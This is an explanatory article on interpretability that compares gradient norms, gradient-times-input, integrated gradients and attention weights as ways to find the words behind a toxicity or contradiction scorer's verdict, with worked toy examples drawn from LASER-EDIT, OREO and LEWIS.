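# Finding the words that make a text violate a constraint: gradient norms and attention weights compared

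## The task: from a verdict on a text to the words behind it

Software that screens text usually gives a verdict on the text as a whole. A toxicity classifier takes a comment and returns a single number estimating how likely readers are to find it toxic. A contradiction checker takes two sentences and estimates whether the second is compatible with the first. Neither output identifies the words that led to it. Localisation is the task of finding the runs of words, or spans, that are responsible for a model's verdict on a text.

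A constraint is a requirement for a text, such as being non-toxic or not contradicting a premise. A scorer is a model that gives a text one number for how far it meets or breaks a constraint, and a classifier is one kind of scorer. Anyone who can run the scorer can also read two signals from it that help find the words behind a violation. The gradient norm measures how sharply the score would respond to a small change in one word's numerical representation. The attention weight is the share that one word receives when the scorer combines information from across the text. Each signal gives every word a number, and the two can point to different words in the same sentence.

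### Who needs the words

Moderators often need to know which words led to a verdict, as well as the verdict itself. Sarker, Sultana and colleagues (2023), in *ToxiSpanSE*, built a detector for code review, the comments software developers leave on each other's work, because a label on a whole comment does not show a moderator the specific reason for it. Their annotators marked the toxic spans in 3,757 toxic comments, and they used those marks to train the detector to highlight such spans. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) adds that highlighted spans help moderators choose an intervention that suits their community, since toxic language changes over time and differs between communities. But marking spans by hand is slow, and someone would have to repeat it for every new constraint. A scorer can be trained with only a label on each whole text, so a method that uses a trained scorer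 to find the responsible words avoids this work.

An editor, whether a person or a program that repairs the output of a large language model, must find the words that violate a constraint before changing them. According to *LASER-EDIT* (Son, Eom and colleagues, 2024), when a program discards a faulty text and generates a new one, the new text may break a constraint that the old one met, and a human reviewer can no longer follow what changed. If the program can locate the spans that caused the violation, it can leave the rest of the text unchanged.

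An auditor instead wants to know whether a model reaches correct verdicts for the right reasons. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) make this case in their survey, *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, citing the European Union's data protection regulation, which refers to "meaningful explanations of the logic involved" in automated decisions. They call an explanation local when it covers a single decision and global when it covers a model's whole logic. Localisation provides a local explanation. It may show that the word "idiot" made one comment fail without showing how the scorer would treat the next comment containing that word.

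### How a scorer reads a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words usually form one token each, while rarer ones split into several. *Locate&Edit* (Son and Lee, 2024) gives the example of "moron", which can become "mor" and "on". The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of several hundred numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position by mixing in information from the other positions, and the attention weights are the proportions of that mixture. By the last layer, the vector at "idiot" depends on the whole sentence.

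Most scorers in this field are encoder classifiers built on models such as BERT and RoBERTa, in which each position can use the text on both sides of it. An encoder classifier puts a special CLS token in front of the text, which does not represent any word. The token's final vector collects the information needed for the verdict, and a small output layer turns that vector into the score. Because the score is computed from this single vector, it does not show which words were responsible for it.

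Many systems express the score as an energy, a number that is lower when the text meets the constraint better. A common choice is

E = −log p

where p is the scorer's estimate of the probability that the text meets the constraint, and log is the natural logarithm. A text with p = 0.99 has an energy of about 0.01. At p = 0.5 the energy is 0.69, and at p = 0.05 it is 3.0. The user sets a threshold, and a text passes when its energy falls below it.

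An energy function only has to rank texts, so it doesn't have to follow this formula or give values that convert to probabilities. Son and colleagues use −log p for toxicity and contradiction. For a third task, in which a set of statements must be free of contradiction, they use a scorer trained only to give consistent sets lower energy than inconsistent ones by some margin, so its energies can't be interpreted as probabilities.

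The threshold determines which texts reach the localisation stage. Son and colleagues set it at −log 0.95 for toxicity, so a text fails unless the scorer assigns at least a 95% probability to its being harmless. This is far stricter than −log 0.39, the threshold at which the same scorer best separates toxic from non-toxic texts. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for ten non-toxic continuations of each of 250 harmless prompts and edited 332 of the 2,500 results. Some texts that fail such a test may contain no word that a reader would object to.

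The scorer's training also matters for localisation. The toxicity scorer in LASER-EDIT is a RoBERTa model with 110 million parameters, trained on about 47,000 news comments. The target for each comment was the share of annotators who had called it toxic, instead of a yes-or-no label. The reasoning is that a scorer that can distinguish two nearly identical texts, one faulty and one sound, probably relies on the fault itself and not on some accidental feature of the data. This is plausible but has not been measured directly. Son and Lee found that graded labels led to better control over the final text, but they did not test whether the labels improved the choice of words to edit.

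### From score to edit and back

LASER-EDIT makes a useful model of the whole task because it puts localisation to work and then checks the outcome. The method first appeared in 2024 as Locate&Edit, and its authors have since rewritten it under the new name. It runs as a loop:

1. Score the text. If its energy is below the threshold, stop.
2. Give each token a score of its own, using either the gradient norm or the attention weight.
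3. Select the spans with high token scores.
4. Edit those spans and leave the rest as it was.
5. Score the edited text, and repeat if it still fails and the limit on rounds allows.

To edit the text, the program can replace the selected spans with blanks and have a large language model fill them in. Alternatively, a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps, can propose several candidates for each blank, and the scorer helps rank the combinations. The program then takes the most fluent version that passes the threshold. It may also delete a span.

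In one of the paper's examples of the loop, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to continue a sentence about the Darwin Award, a joke prize for people who die through their own foolishness. Its continuation contained "stupid" and "idiocy", and an outside toxicity service rated it 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The localisation step picked out both words. When a large language model did the editing, it left "stupid" in place, and the rating fell only to 0.45. The edit guided by the scorer replaced both words and lowered the rating to 0.16, but it changed "idiocy" to "selflessness", so the text now describes people who accidentally kill themselves through acts of selflessness. Because an edit can be poor even when the right words were found, the edited text is only an indirect test of the localisation.

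Sometimes the faulty unit is larger than a word. In a set of question-and-answer pairs about a picture, one answer may be that there is no sidewalk and another that a woman is standing on it. For such sets, Son and colleagues take the average or median of the token scores within each pair and pick the pair with the highest result. To find every faulty pair, they remove that pair and repeat until the remaining set is consistent.

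### The selection rule

LASER-EDIT uses the same rule to turn token scores into spans for both signals, so any difference between the spans comes from the signals. The rule keeps every token whose score is at or above the average for the text. If it keeps only part of a word, it adds the rest, so if it keeps "mor", it also adds "on". It then merges neighbouring kept tokens into one span. A cap limits the total number of tokens, to seven for toxicity and contradiction. The 2024 version also limited the selection to two thirds of a text.

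Take the sentence "The waiter was an idiot today", with invented token scores:

| Token | The | waiter | was | an | idiot | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The six tokens' scores add up to 2.4, so the average is 0.4. Only "idiot" and "today" reach it. They are adjacent, so they merge into the span "idiot today", and the cap has no effect.

Most people would say that "idiot" is the only word at fault. It was the second most frequent toxic word, after "stupid", in the training data of a competition on finding toxic spans, according to *UniParma at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021). Recall and precision measure how good the selection is. Recall is the share of the responsible words that the method selected, which is 1 here because the rule selected the only such word. Precision is the share of the selected words that are responsible, which is 1/2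 because the rule also selected "today".

Recall matters more than precision for editing, because an editor who receives "idiot today" can put "today" back but can't remove "idiot" if the method never selected it. Son and colleagues mainly report recall for this reason. A moderator reviewing hundreds of highlighted comments may well prefer precision. Recall is also inadequate on its own, because a method can achieve perfect recall by selecting every word.

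The average is a convenient cut-off because it adapts to each text, so nobody has to decide in advance how many words to select or what score counts as high. But one very high score can raise the average above the scores of other offending words. In "The waiter was an idiot and a liar", suppose "idiot" scores 6.0, "liar" scores 0.7 and the other six words score 0.1 each. The average is then about 0.91, so "liar" falls below it even though its score is seven times that of an ordinary word. A second round could catch "liar" once "idiot" is gone, but Son and colleagues allow only one round in their main toxicity and contradiction experiments.

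The rule also selects at least one token in every text, even a harmless one, because the highest score is never below the average. If all the scores are equal, every token qualifies and only the cap limits the selection. Multiplying or dividing all the scores by a thousand doesn't change which tokens are selected. The selected spans therefore don't show whether anything is wrong with the text. Only the threshold on the energy determines that, and when the scorer rejects a text by mistake, the rule still selects words as the cause.

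### Blame, cause and repair

"Which words are responsible?" can mean which words people would blame, which words most influenced the scorer's number, or which words must change for the text to pass. These questions are easy to confuse in the waiter sentence because the answer to all three is "idiot", at least if the scorer is any good.

The words people blame for a violation may differ from the words that drove the detector's score, and from the words that need changing for the text to pass. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "I hate women". People who mark toxic spans would probably mark only "hate", and *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* counts it as an error when a model includes the target of the abuse. But a sound hate speech detector has to respond to both words, since "I hate oranges" is not hate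 speech, and changing either word would let the sentence pass. If a faulty detector flagged any mention of women, "women" would drive the score, but people would still blame "hate". Changing "hate" to "love" would not help, because "I love women" would also be flagged.

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) reports that hate speech classifiers are over-sensitive to group names such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black". In one example, a BERT classifier labelled a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans as hate speech. A person asked to mark the abusive words in that sentence would mark none. If the paper's diagnosis is right, a localisation method that accurately reported the classifier's behaviour would select "black", and a comparison with human marks would count that selection as an error. The selection would be useful to someone auditing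 the classifier, but an automatic editor would use it to delete "black" from a news report.

Balkır and colleagues argue that a single importance score for each word hides the difference between necessity and sufficiency, so they compute both. A word's necessity is high if replacing it tends to flip the verdict, and its sufficiency is high if the verdict tends to stay the same when other words change around it. To estimate both, they blank out random subsets of the words and have a language model fill the gaps, after training it further on neutral text so that the fillings do not add hate. In a good hate speech detector, "women" should have high necessity and low sufficiency. They reasoned that if its sufficiency is high, the detector will raise false alarms over neutral statements about women, and if its necessity is low, it will raise them over harsh remarks about things like cauliflower.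 Their tests linked the two values to different kinds of false alarm. A gradient norm or an attention weight gives only one number for each word, so neither can separate necessity from sufficiency.

There may be no single answer to which words must change. In another LASER-EDIT example, the premise says that Egypt submitted the film *Destiny* for an Academy Award but that it did not become a nominee, while the faulty sentence says it was nominated. One edit inserted "not" before "nominated", and another replaced "nominated" so that the film "was the submission". Outside classifiers accepted both. Marking the responsible span in such a sentence requires choosing among several possible repairs, and two careful people may choose differently.

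### Faithfulness and plausibility

Research on explanations calls two of these standards plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In localisation, plausibility means agreement with the spans that people would mark, and faithfulness means that the selected words drove the score. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps both terms and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal. An editor who only wants the text to pass cares mainly about utility.

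Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds reasonable but does not describe what the model did. The judge would trust the prediction for reasons that played no part in producing it. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Annotators' labels do not help either, because they record what the model should have relied on, and an explanation must also account for the model's errors.

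Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

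No short explanation can be strictly faithful, because a summary of a large computation must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for judging faithfulness by degree, which may vary with the model, the task and even the individual text. They also point out that every list of token scores relies on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently. "I hate women" violates this assumption, because neither "hate" nor "women" alone would be enough for a sound detector to flag the text. High scores for both words don't show whether they acted together or separately.

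How much each standard matters depends on the use. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues this for the explanations that language models give of their own answers. A moderator who has to justify a decision to a commenter needs spans that the commenter will recognise as the problem. An auditor looking for bias needs faithful spans, especially when they look wrong. The two standards can conflict. Sun compared several ways of highlighting input text and found a tension between faithfulness and agreement with human annotations.

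Spans marked by people can still provide some evidence about faithfulness, but only if the scorer reaches its verdicts for the reasons people would give. In that case, the words people blame are also the words that drove the score, so a method that finds them is faithful to the scorer. The auditor can't assume that a given scorer meets this condition, because that is what the audit was meant to find out.

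## Gradient norms: what they measure and where they mislead

The scorer's energy has a derivative with respect to each number in a token's embedding. Together these derivatives form the token's gradient. The gradient norm, used as the token score s, is the length of that gradient:

s = ‖∇E‖ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

where d₁ to dₙ are the derivatives of E with respect to the n numbers in the embedding. Length in this sense is also known as the L2 norm. If an embedding had only two numbers, with derivatives 0.3 and −0.4, the token would score 0.5.

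### Where the formula comes from

Suppose someone moves one token's embedding by a small vector δ and leaves the other tokens alone. To a first approximation, the energy changes by

ΔE ≈ ∇E · δ = ‖∇E‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and the gradient. The cosine is never above 1, so a movement of a given length can raise the energy by at most the norm times that length. The opposite movement lowers it by the same amount. With a norm of 0.5, a movement of length 0.01 can raise or lower the energy by about 0.005.

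Replacing "idiot" with "person" moves the embedding all the way to another word's vector, a much larger change than the small ones a gradient describes. There may also be no word in the steepest direction. The gradient's linear approximation is reliable only near the original embedding, so a high norm doesn't guarantee that any replacement will change the score much.

To obtain the gradients, a program first runs the scorer forward on the text and keeps the intermediate results. It then works backwards from the energy to the embeddings, using the chain rule at each layer to combine the derivatives it already has with those of the layer. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every token. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that this takes a single line of code in a common framework and is very fast. Blanking out each word in turn and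 rescoring the text would take n + 1 forward passes for a text of n words.

The gradient also covers every route by which an embedding can influence the score. It depends only on the function the scorer computes, so two networks that give the same output for every possible input also have the same gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this property implementation invariance. Networks that agree only on ordinary texts can have different gradients, so someone could deliberately manipulate the gradients without changing the scores on those texts.

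### From pixels to spans

The method began with images, when Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of a picture by their influence on a classifier's score. They started from a linear score, w·I + b, where I is the list of pixel values and a larger weight in w means a more important pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given picture, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixel values. Large derivatives mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Since a colour pixel has three values, they took the largest of its three absolute derivatives.

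Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object in the picture, so they used them to draw boxes around objects in a localisation competition. Their classifier had learned only from labels on whole images, much as a toxicity scorer learns from labels on whole comments. Their localisation error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose training was not limited to such labels. They also had to extend the selected regions to neighbouring areas of similar colour, because the derivatives might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

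Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the idea to words. They trained three recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. For each word, they took the absolute value of the derivative with respect to each of the embedding's 60 dimensions and plotted them as a heatmap. In "I hate the movie", all three networks had their largest values at "hate".

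OREO, a program that makes sentences simpler or more formal, extended the use of gradient norms from explaining a verdict to choosing what to edit. In *Text Revision by On-the-Fly Representation Optimization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a RoBERTa model to estimate the probability that a sentence has the target style. Their loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it works as an energy. OREO computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the hidden states of the embedding layer, the vectors that enter the first transformer layer, and scores each token by the gradient's L2 norm. The aim is to revise the token whose modification would most increase the probability of the target style.

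OREO then scores every run of up to four tokens and edits the run with the highest score. For a run of N tokens with token scores a₁ to a_N, the score is

(a₁ + … + a_N) / (N + 1)

The extra 1 in the denominator allows the program to choose spans longer than one token. A plain average would always be highest for the single best token, so the program would never choose a longer span unless there was a tie. In one of the paper's examples, OREO selects "so dope u" from the sentence "Your work so dope u should publish it!" Take invented scores of 3 for "dope", 2 each for "so" and "u", and 1 for "should". The span "dope" gets 3/2 = 1.5, "so dope" gets 5/3 ≈ 1.67, and "so dope u" gets 7/4 = 1.75. Adding "should" lowers the result to 8/5 = 1.6, so the program stops at "so dope u". In general, a neighbour joins the span only if its score is higher than the span's current score.

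OREO leaves named entities out of the selected span to avoid damaging the sentence. It edits one span per round, for up to four rounds, and computes new gradients each time. Before filling the gap, it also uses the gradient to shift the hidden states a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the loss, so the new words fit the target style better.

Son and colleagues took the gradient norm from OREO for LASER-EDIT, where the above-average rule replaces the search for the best single run.

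### Energy, probability or logit

A scorer usually produces a raw number, the logit, before converting it into a probability. A program can take the gradient of the logit, the probability or the energy. When there is only one logit, g, the scorer converts it with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If p is the probability that the text meets the constraint and E = −log p, the chain rule gives

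∇E = −(1 − p) ∇g

The factor 1 − p depends on the whole text, so it is the same for every token. The gradient norms of E and g therefore rank the tokens in the same order, and the above-average rule selects the same tokens with either. The gradient of p is p(1 − p)∇g, which also differs from ∇g only by a common factor.

This factor makes it hard to compare norms between texts. It is 0.95 when p = 0.05 but only 0.1 when p = 0.9. If the same insult had the same logit gradient in two texts with these values of p, its energy gradient would be more than nine times as large in the first. The logit gradient is therefore better for ranking words across a collection of comments.

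With several logits, the choice can change the ranking within a text. A contradiction checker often has three, for entailment, neutrality and contradiction, and converts them together with the softmax function, which makes the three probabilities add up to 1. For E = −log p_c, where c is the chosen class, the gradient is

∇E = Σ p_j (∇g_j − ∇g_c)

summed over all the classes j. Each token's energy gradient now mixes its gradients for several logits, and the mixture needn't be proportional to ∇g_c alone. Take two classes and two words with one-number embeddings. Moving the first word's embedding raises both logits at a rate of 2. Moving the second word's embedding raises the chosen logit at a rate of 1 and lowers the other at the same rate. By the chosen logit alone, the first word scores 2 and the second scores 1. But raising both logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the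 first word's energy gradient is 0 and the second's is 2(1 − p_c) in size. The order is reversed.

Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit to the probability when they generated images typical of a class, because optimising the image can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. That is a drawback when the aim is to show what "dog" means to a classifier, but less of one for localisation, since the verdict on a text depends on how the classes' scores compare. The threshold applies to the energy, so the energy is the natural quantity to differentiate.

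In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers with a sigmoid output and found that switching between logit and probability made little difference to their gradient scores, which is consistent with the algebra.

### Reducing a vector to one number

There are several ways to reduce a token's gradient to a single score. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the derivatives. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) describes averaging those absolute values, which gives the same ranking because it only divides every L1 norm by the number of dimensions. The plain mean keeps the signs, so large positive and negative derivatives can cancel. A gradient of (3, −3) has an L2 norm of about 4.2 and an L1 norm of 6, but its mean is 0.

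The L1 and L2 norms can rank gradients differently. Both norms of the gradient (3, 0, 0, 0) are 3, while (1, 1, 1, 1) has an L2 norm of 2 and an L1 norm of 4. Compared with L1, L2 tends to rank gradients concentrated in a few dimensions higher. L2 fits the derivation above, which limits the total distance the embedding moves. L1 would be the right measure if each dimension could move separately by up to a fixed amount. Individual embedding dimensions usually have no particular meaning, so there is little reason to treat them separately, and L2 seems the better default. When Bastings and colleagues planted words in texts to see which methods would find them, L1 and L2 did equally well for BERT, while the plain mean did very badly.

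### When every word has the same slope

The gradient norm can fail completely on a very simple scorer. Suppose a scorer multiplies each token's embedding x by the same weight vector w and adds up the results:

E = w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ

The gradient for every token is w, so every token has the same gradient norm. The scores contain no information about which word is responsible, and the above-average rule selects every token up to its cap.

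Suppose this scorer uses one-number embeddings and w = 2, with an embedding of 3 for "idiot" and 0.5 for "waiter". "Idiot" then adds 6 to the energy and "waiter" adds 1, but both have a gradient norm of 2 because the words share one weight and differ only in their embeddings, which don't affect the norm. Simonyan and colleagues could treat the size of a weight as a measure of importance because each pixel had its own weight.

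*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) criticises the use of first derivatives by Li, Chen and colleagues for assuming that the score is a linear combination of the input features. Even when that assumption holds exactly, as in this scorer, the derivative alone does not give a word's contribution. The gradient norm measures what Bastings and Filippova call sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes. They distinguish this from saliency, which is the effect that each input word had on the prediction.

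A transformer mixes information between positions and has many non-linear steps, so its gradients usually differ from token to token. Those differences may well point to the words responsible for the violation, but the definition of the norm doesn't guarantee it.

### When the slope is flat

The norm can also miss a word because the scorer has already reached its maximum response. Suppose "idiot" and "liar" have strengths a and b, and the energy is

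E = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b))

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With no insults, a = b = 0 and the energy is 0. It rises as the insults get stronger, reaches 1 when their strengths add up to 1, and stays there. When a = b = 1, the total is 2, well into the flat region. Both gradients are 0, although the insults are the only reason that the energy is 1 and not 0. This is known as saturation.

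In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use a small network with the same behaviour and point out that deleting words one at a time also fails on it. If only "idiot" is deleted, "liar" still has strength 1 and the energy stays at 1. Deleting only "liar" has the same result, so the energy falls only when both insults are removed. The offending words may therefore be harder to localise in a text with several insults than in a text with one, even though the verdict is clearer.

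In a larger scorer, the norm may select the wrong word instead of none. If the example also contains a neutral word of strength c that adds 0.1c to the energy, the norms are 0 for both insults and 0.1 for the neutral word. The average is about 0.03, so only the neutral word is selected.

Saturation inside the network can distort the ranking of words by gradient norm, because it can shrink the gradients of some words much more than those of others. The sigmoid at the end of a scorer also saturates when the scorer is confident, but it shrinks every word's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

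Li, Chen and colleagues found a possible case in a trained model. Their simplest network correctly rated "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, yet the derivatives were large only in the second clause. The network rated "though the plot is interesting" on its own as positive with high confidence, so the negative rating must have come from the first clause, despite its small derivatives. The researchers concluded that first derivatives only roughly approximate each word's contribution and may not be enough for highly non-linear models. One of their other networks did have its largest derivatives in the first clause, so the problem depends on the scorer as well as the sentence.

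### Words that count against a violation

A gradient norm is a length, so it is never negative and can't distinguish words that cause a violation from words that count against it. Suppose a comment calls someone a "lovable idiot", and the scorer's energy is 2a − 2b, where a and b are the strengths of "idiot" and "lovable". Both words have a norm of 2, although "idiot" raises the energy and "lovable" lowers it. Mohebbi and colleagues make the same point about absolute values, which measure sensitivity but not the direction of a word's contribution.

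A moderator who sees "lovable" highlighted as toxic will probably lose confidence in the tool. An automatic editor may replace "lovable" and make the comment worse, although it can reject the edit if it rescores the result. But an auditor may find both words useful, since both affect the verdict.

Bastings and colleagues found the L2 norm the most useful of the methods they tried for finding planted words in BERT, so they disagree with researchers who consider it unsuitable because it has no sign. A method can do without signs when the words it has to find all push towards the verdict. Their argument is weaker for a sentence such as "he is not an idiot", where the word that matters may lower the energy.

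### Gradient times input

A simple way to bring back the sign is to multiply the gradient by the embedding itself:

x · ∇E = ‖x‖ ‖∇E‖ cos θ

This is the dot product of the two vectors, and θ is the angle between them. Unlike the gradient norm, it also depends on the length of the embedding and the angle. A positive result means the token raises the energy, so an editor would look for the highest positive values. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) uses this product to combine the scores of the separate embedding dimensions into one score per word.

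*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order approximation of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The approximation is exact in the scorer that adds up w·x, where it gives "idiot" 6 and "waiter" 1. For "lovable idiot", it gives 2 and −2. The method needs no more passes through the network than the gradient norm does.

Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help with saturation, because a gradient of zero is still zero after multiplication. Shrikumar and colleagues also describe an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a unit outputs 0 until its input passes 10, and then outputs the amount above 10. At an input of 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the slope is 1, so gradient times input assigns the input a contribution of 10.01. Just below 10, it assigns 0. A small change in a word's representation can therefore cause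 a large jump in its score.

The method also depends on a reference point. As Shrikumar and colleagues note, it compares each embedding with a vector of zeros, which is not the embedding of any word. An editor wants to know how the score would change if a different word were used, and that change may even have the opposite sign. The gradient norm needs no reference point, but they consider this a limitation because the norm then describes the scorer's behaviour only at a single point.

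### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by taking gradients at many points instead of one. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input with no signal, such as a text whose embeddings are all zero. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text, averages each token's gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the token's embedding has moved:

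IG = (x − b) · (1/m) Σ ∇E(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

Inside E, x is the embeddings of the whole text and b is those of the whole baseline. In the factor in front, x and b are the embedding of a single token and its baseline. The gradient is taken with respect to that token's embedding, and m is the number of steps.

In the saturated example, the line runs from a = b = 0 to a = b = 1. In the first half, the insults' total strength is below 1 and each has a gradient of 1. In the second half, both gradients are 0. The average gradient is therefore 1/2 for each insult, and the two resulting scores add up to the full rise in energy from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients always have this property, called completeness. With enough steps, the token scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline.

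The table shows the results of applying the three methods to four small scorers, each with two words of strengths a and b. Each cell gives the score for a, then the score for b.

| Energy | Strengths | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 2b | a = 3, b = 0.5 | 2, 2 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b)) | a = 1, b = 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
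| 2a − 2b | a = 1, b = 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
| min(a, b) | a = 1, b = 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the last row, the energy equals the smaller of the two strengths, so the scorer responds only when both words are present, as a good detector should with "I hate women". All three methods give the whole score to the weaker word. A method from economics, which averages over every order in which the words could be added, would instead give each word 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

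The main drawback is computation, because each step requires its own gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the approximation by comparing the total of the token scores with the difference in output, but a correct total doesn't show that the method has divided it correctly among the words.

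Users must also choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector for text because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, though they acknowledge it isn't a valid input. The points on the line between the baseline and the text aren't real texts either, so the averaged gradients come partly from inputs unlike any the scorer was trained on. Bastings and colleagues found that the choice of baseline mattered for BERT, while going from 100 to 1,000 steps rarely helped. Switching between logit and probability also changed the results for integrated gradients. The common factor p(1 − p) varies along the line, so it weights some parts more than others and no longer cancels out.

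Shrikumar and colleagues propose a faster remedy, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes these differences, rather than slopes, backwards through the network. In the saturated example, it also gives each insult 1/2, with only one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, so it can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function.

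*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) reports that experiments could not separate the faults of an explanation method from those of the model, so it justifies integrated gradients with axioms, properties that any good method should have. One axiom, sensitivity, requires a non-zero score for a feature if changing that feature alone from its baseline value changes the output. Plain gradients violate this when such a change affects the output but the slope at the input is zero. Of the methods that average gradients along a path, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs support choosing integrated gradients over similar methods, but they don't establish whether its scores identify the words that a user needs to find.

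## Attention weights: what they measure and where they mislead

A scorer computes its attention weights during the forward pass, so a program can save them without running a backward pass. Each set of weights comes from one attention head, a unit that mixes information between positions in the text. Every layer has several heads that run in parallel. BERT-base, the standard smaller version of BERT, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 sets of weights for each text.

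### One attention head, step by step

A head receives one vector for each position. It multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. To update the CLS token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key at every position, divides by the square root of d, the length of the key, and applies the softmax function:

α_t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / Σ exp(q·k_u / √d)

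where the sum runs over all positions u. The result α_t is the attention weight from the CLS token to token t. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. Suppose the scaled products are 0 for the CLS token itself, 1 for "waiter" and 2 for "idiot". Their exponentials are about 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

The head then adds up the value vectors in these proportions:

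y = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Another matrix transforms y, and the layer adds the results from all its heads to the CLS token's existing vector, a step called a residual connection. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, with a second residual connection around it. Two normalisation steps also rescale the vectors. The attention weights describe only the proportions in the sum y.

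### The token score and its origin

For localisation, Son and colleagues take the weights from the CLS token in one chosen layer and keep the highest weight that any head gives to each token:

s_t = max α_t⁽ʰ⁾, over all heads h in the layer

The idea comes from *LEWIS* (Reid and Zhong, 2021), a system trained to change the style of a sentence, turning negative reviews into positive ones and impolite messages into polite ones. This training needs pairs of sentences that differ only in style, which rarely exist. To make them, LEWIS removes the words that carry the style and has two language models, one per style, fill the gaps. For example, "I had a great time at the theatre" becomes "I ___ at the theatre", which one model might complete with "saw a fantastic movie today" and the other with "got ripped off today".

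In LEWIS, Reid and Zhong trained a RoBERTa classifier to tell the two styles apart and used its attention weights to find the words to remove. They took the weights from the penultimate layer, kept each token's maximum over the heads, and removed every token whose weight was at or above the average. LASER-EDIT uses the same cut-off. The formula in LEWIS doesn't specify which position's attention weights are used, while LASER-EDIT specifies the CLS token.

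Reid and Zhong chose the penultimate layer after inspecting attention matrices for the sentiment task, where its weights seemed to match the words people would pick out as positive or negative. They also cited two earlier papers as evidence that heavily weighted tokens tend to indicate the class. They did not report how often the method found the right words. Their finished system, LEWIS, changed the sentiment of 93.1% of Yelp test sentences, according to a separate classifier. But LEWIS discards any generated sentence that its own classifier assigns to the wrong style, and a trained editor produces the final text, so this result is weak evidence about the localisation step.

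### Large weights on small vectors

A token's contribution to the sum depends on the size of its value vector as well as its weight. In this invented example, the token with the highest weight contributes the least:

| Token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Length of value vector | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Length of contribution | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the weighted vector, where f(x) is the value vector after the further matrix has transformed it. When they ran a pre-trained BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages, the standard deviation of ‖f(x)‖ was on average 22% of its mean, so the correction is moderate for most tokens.

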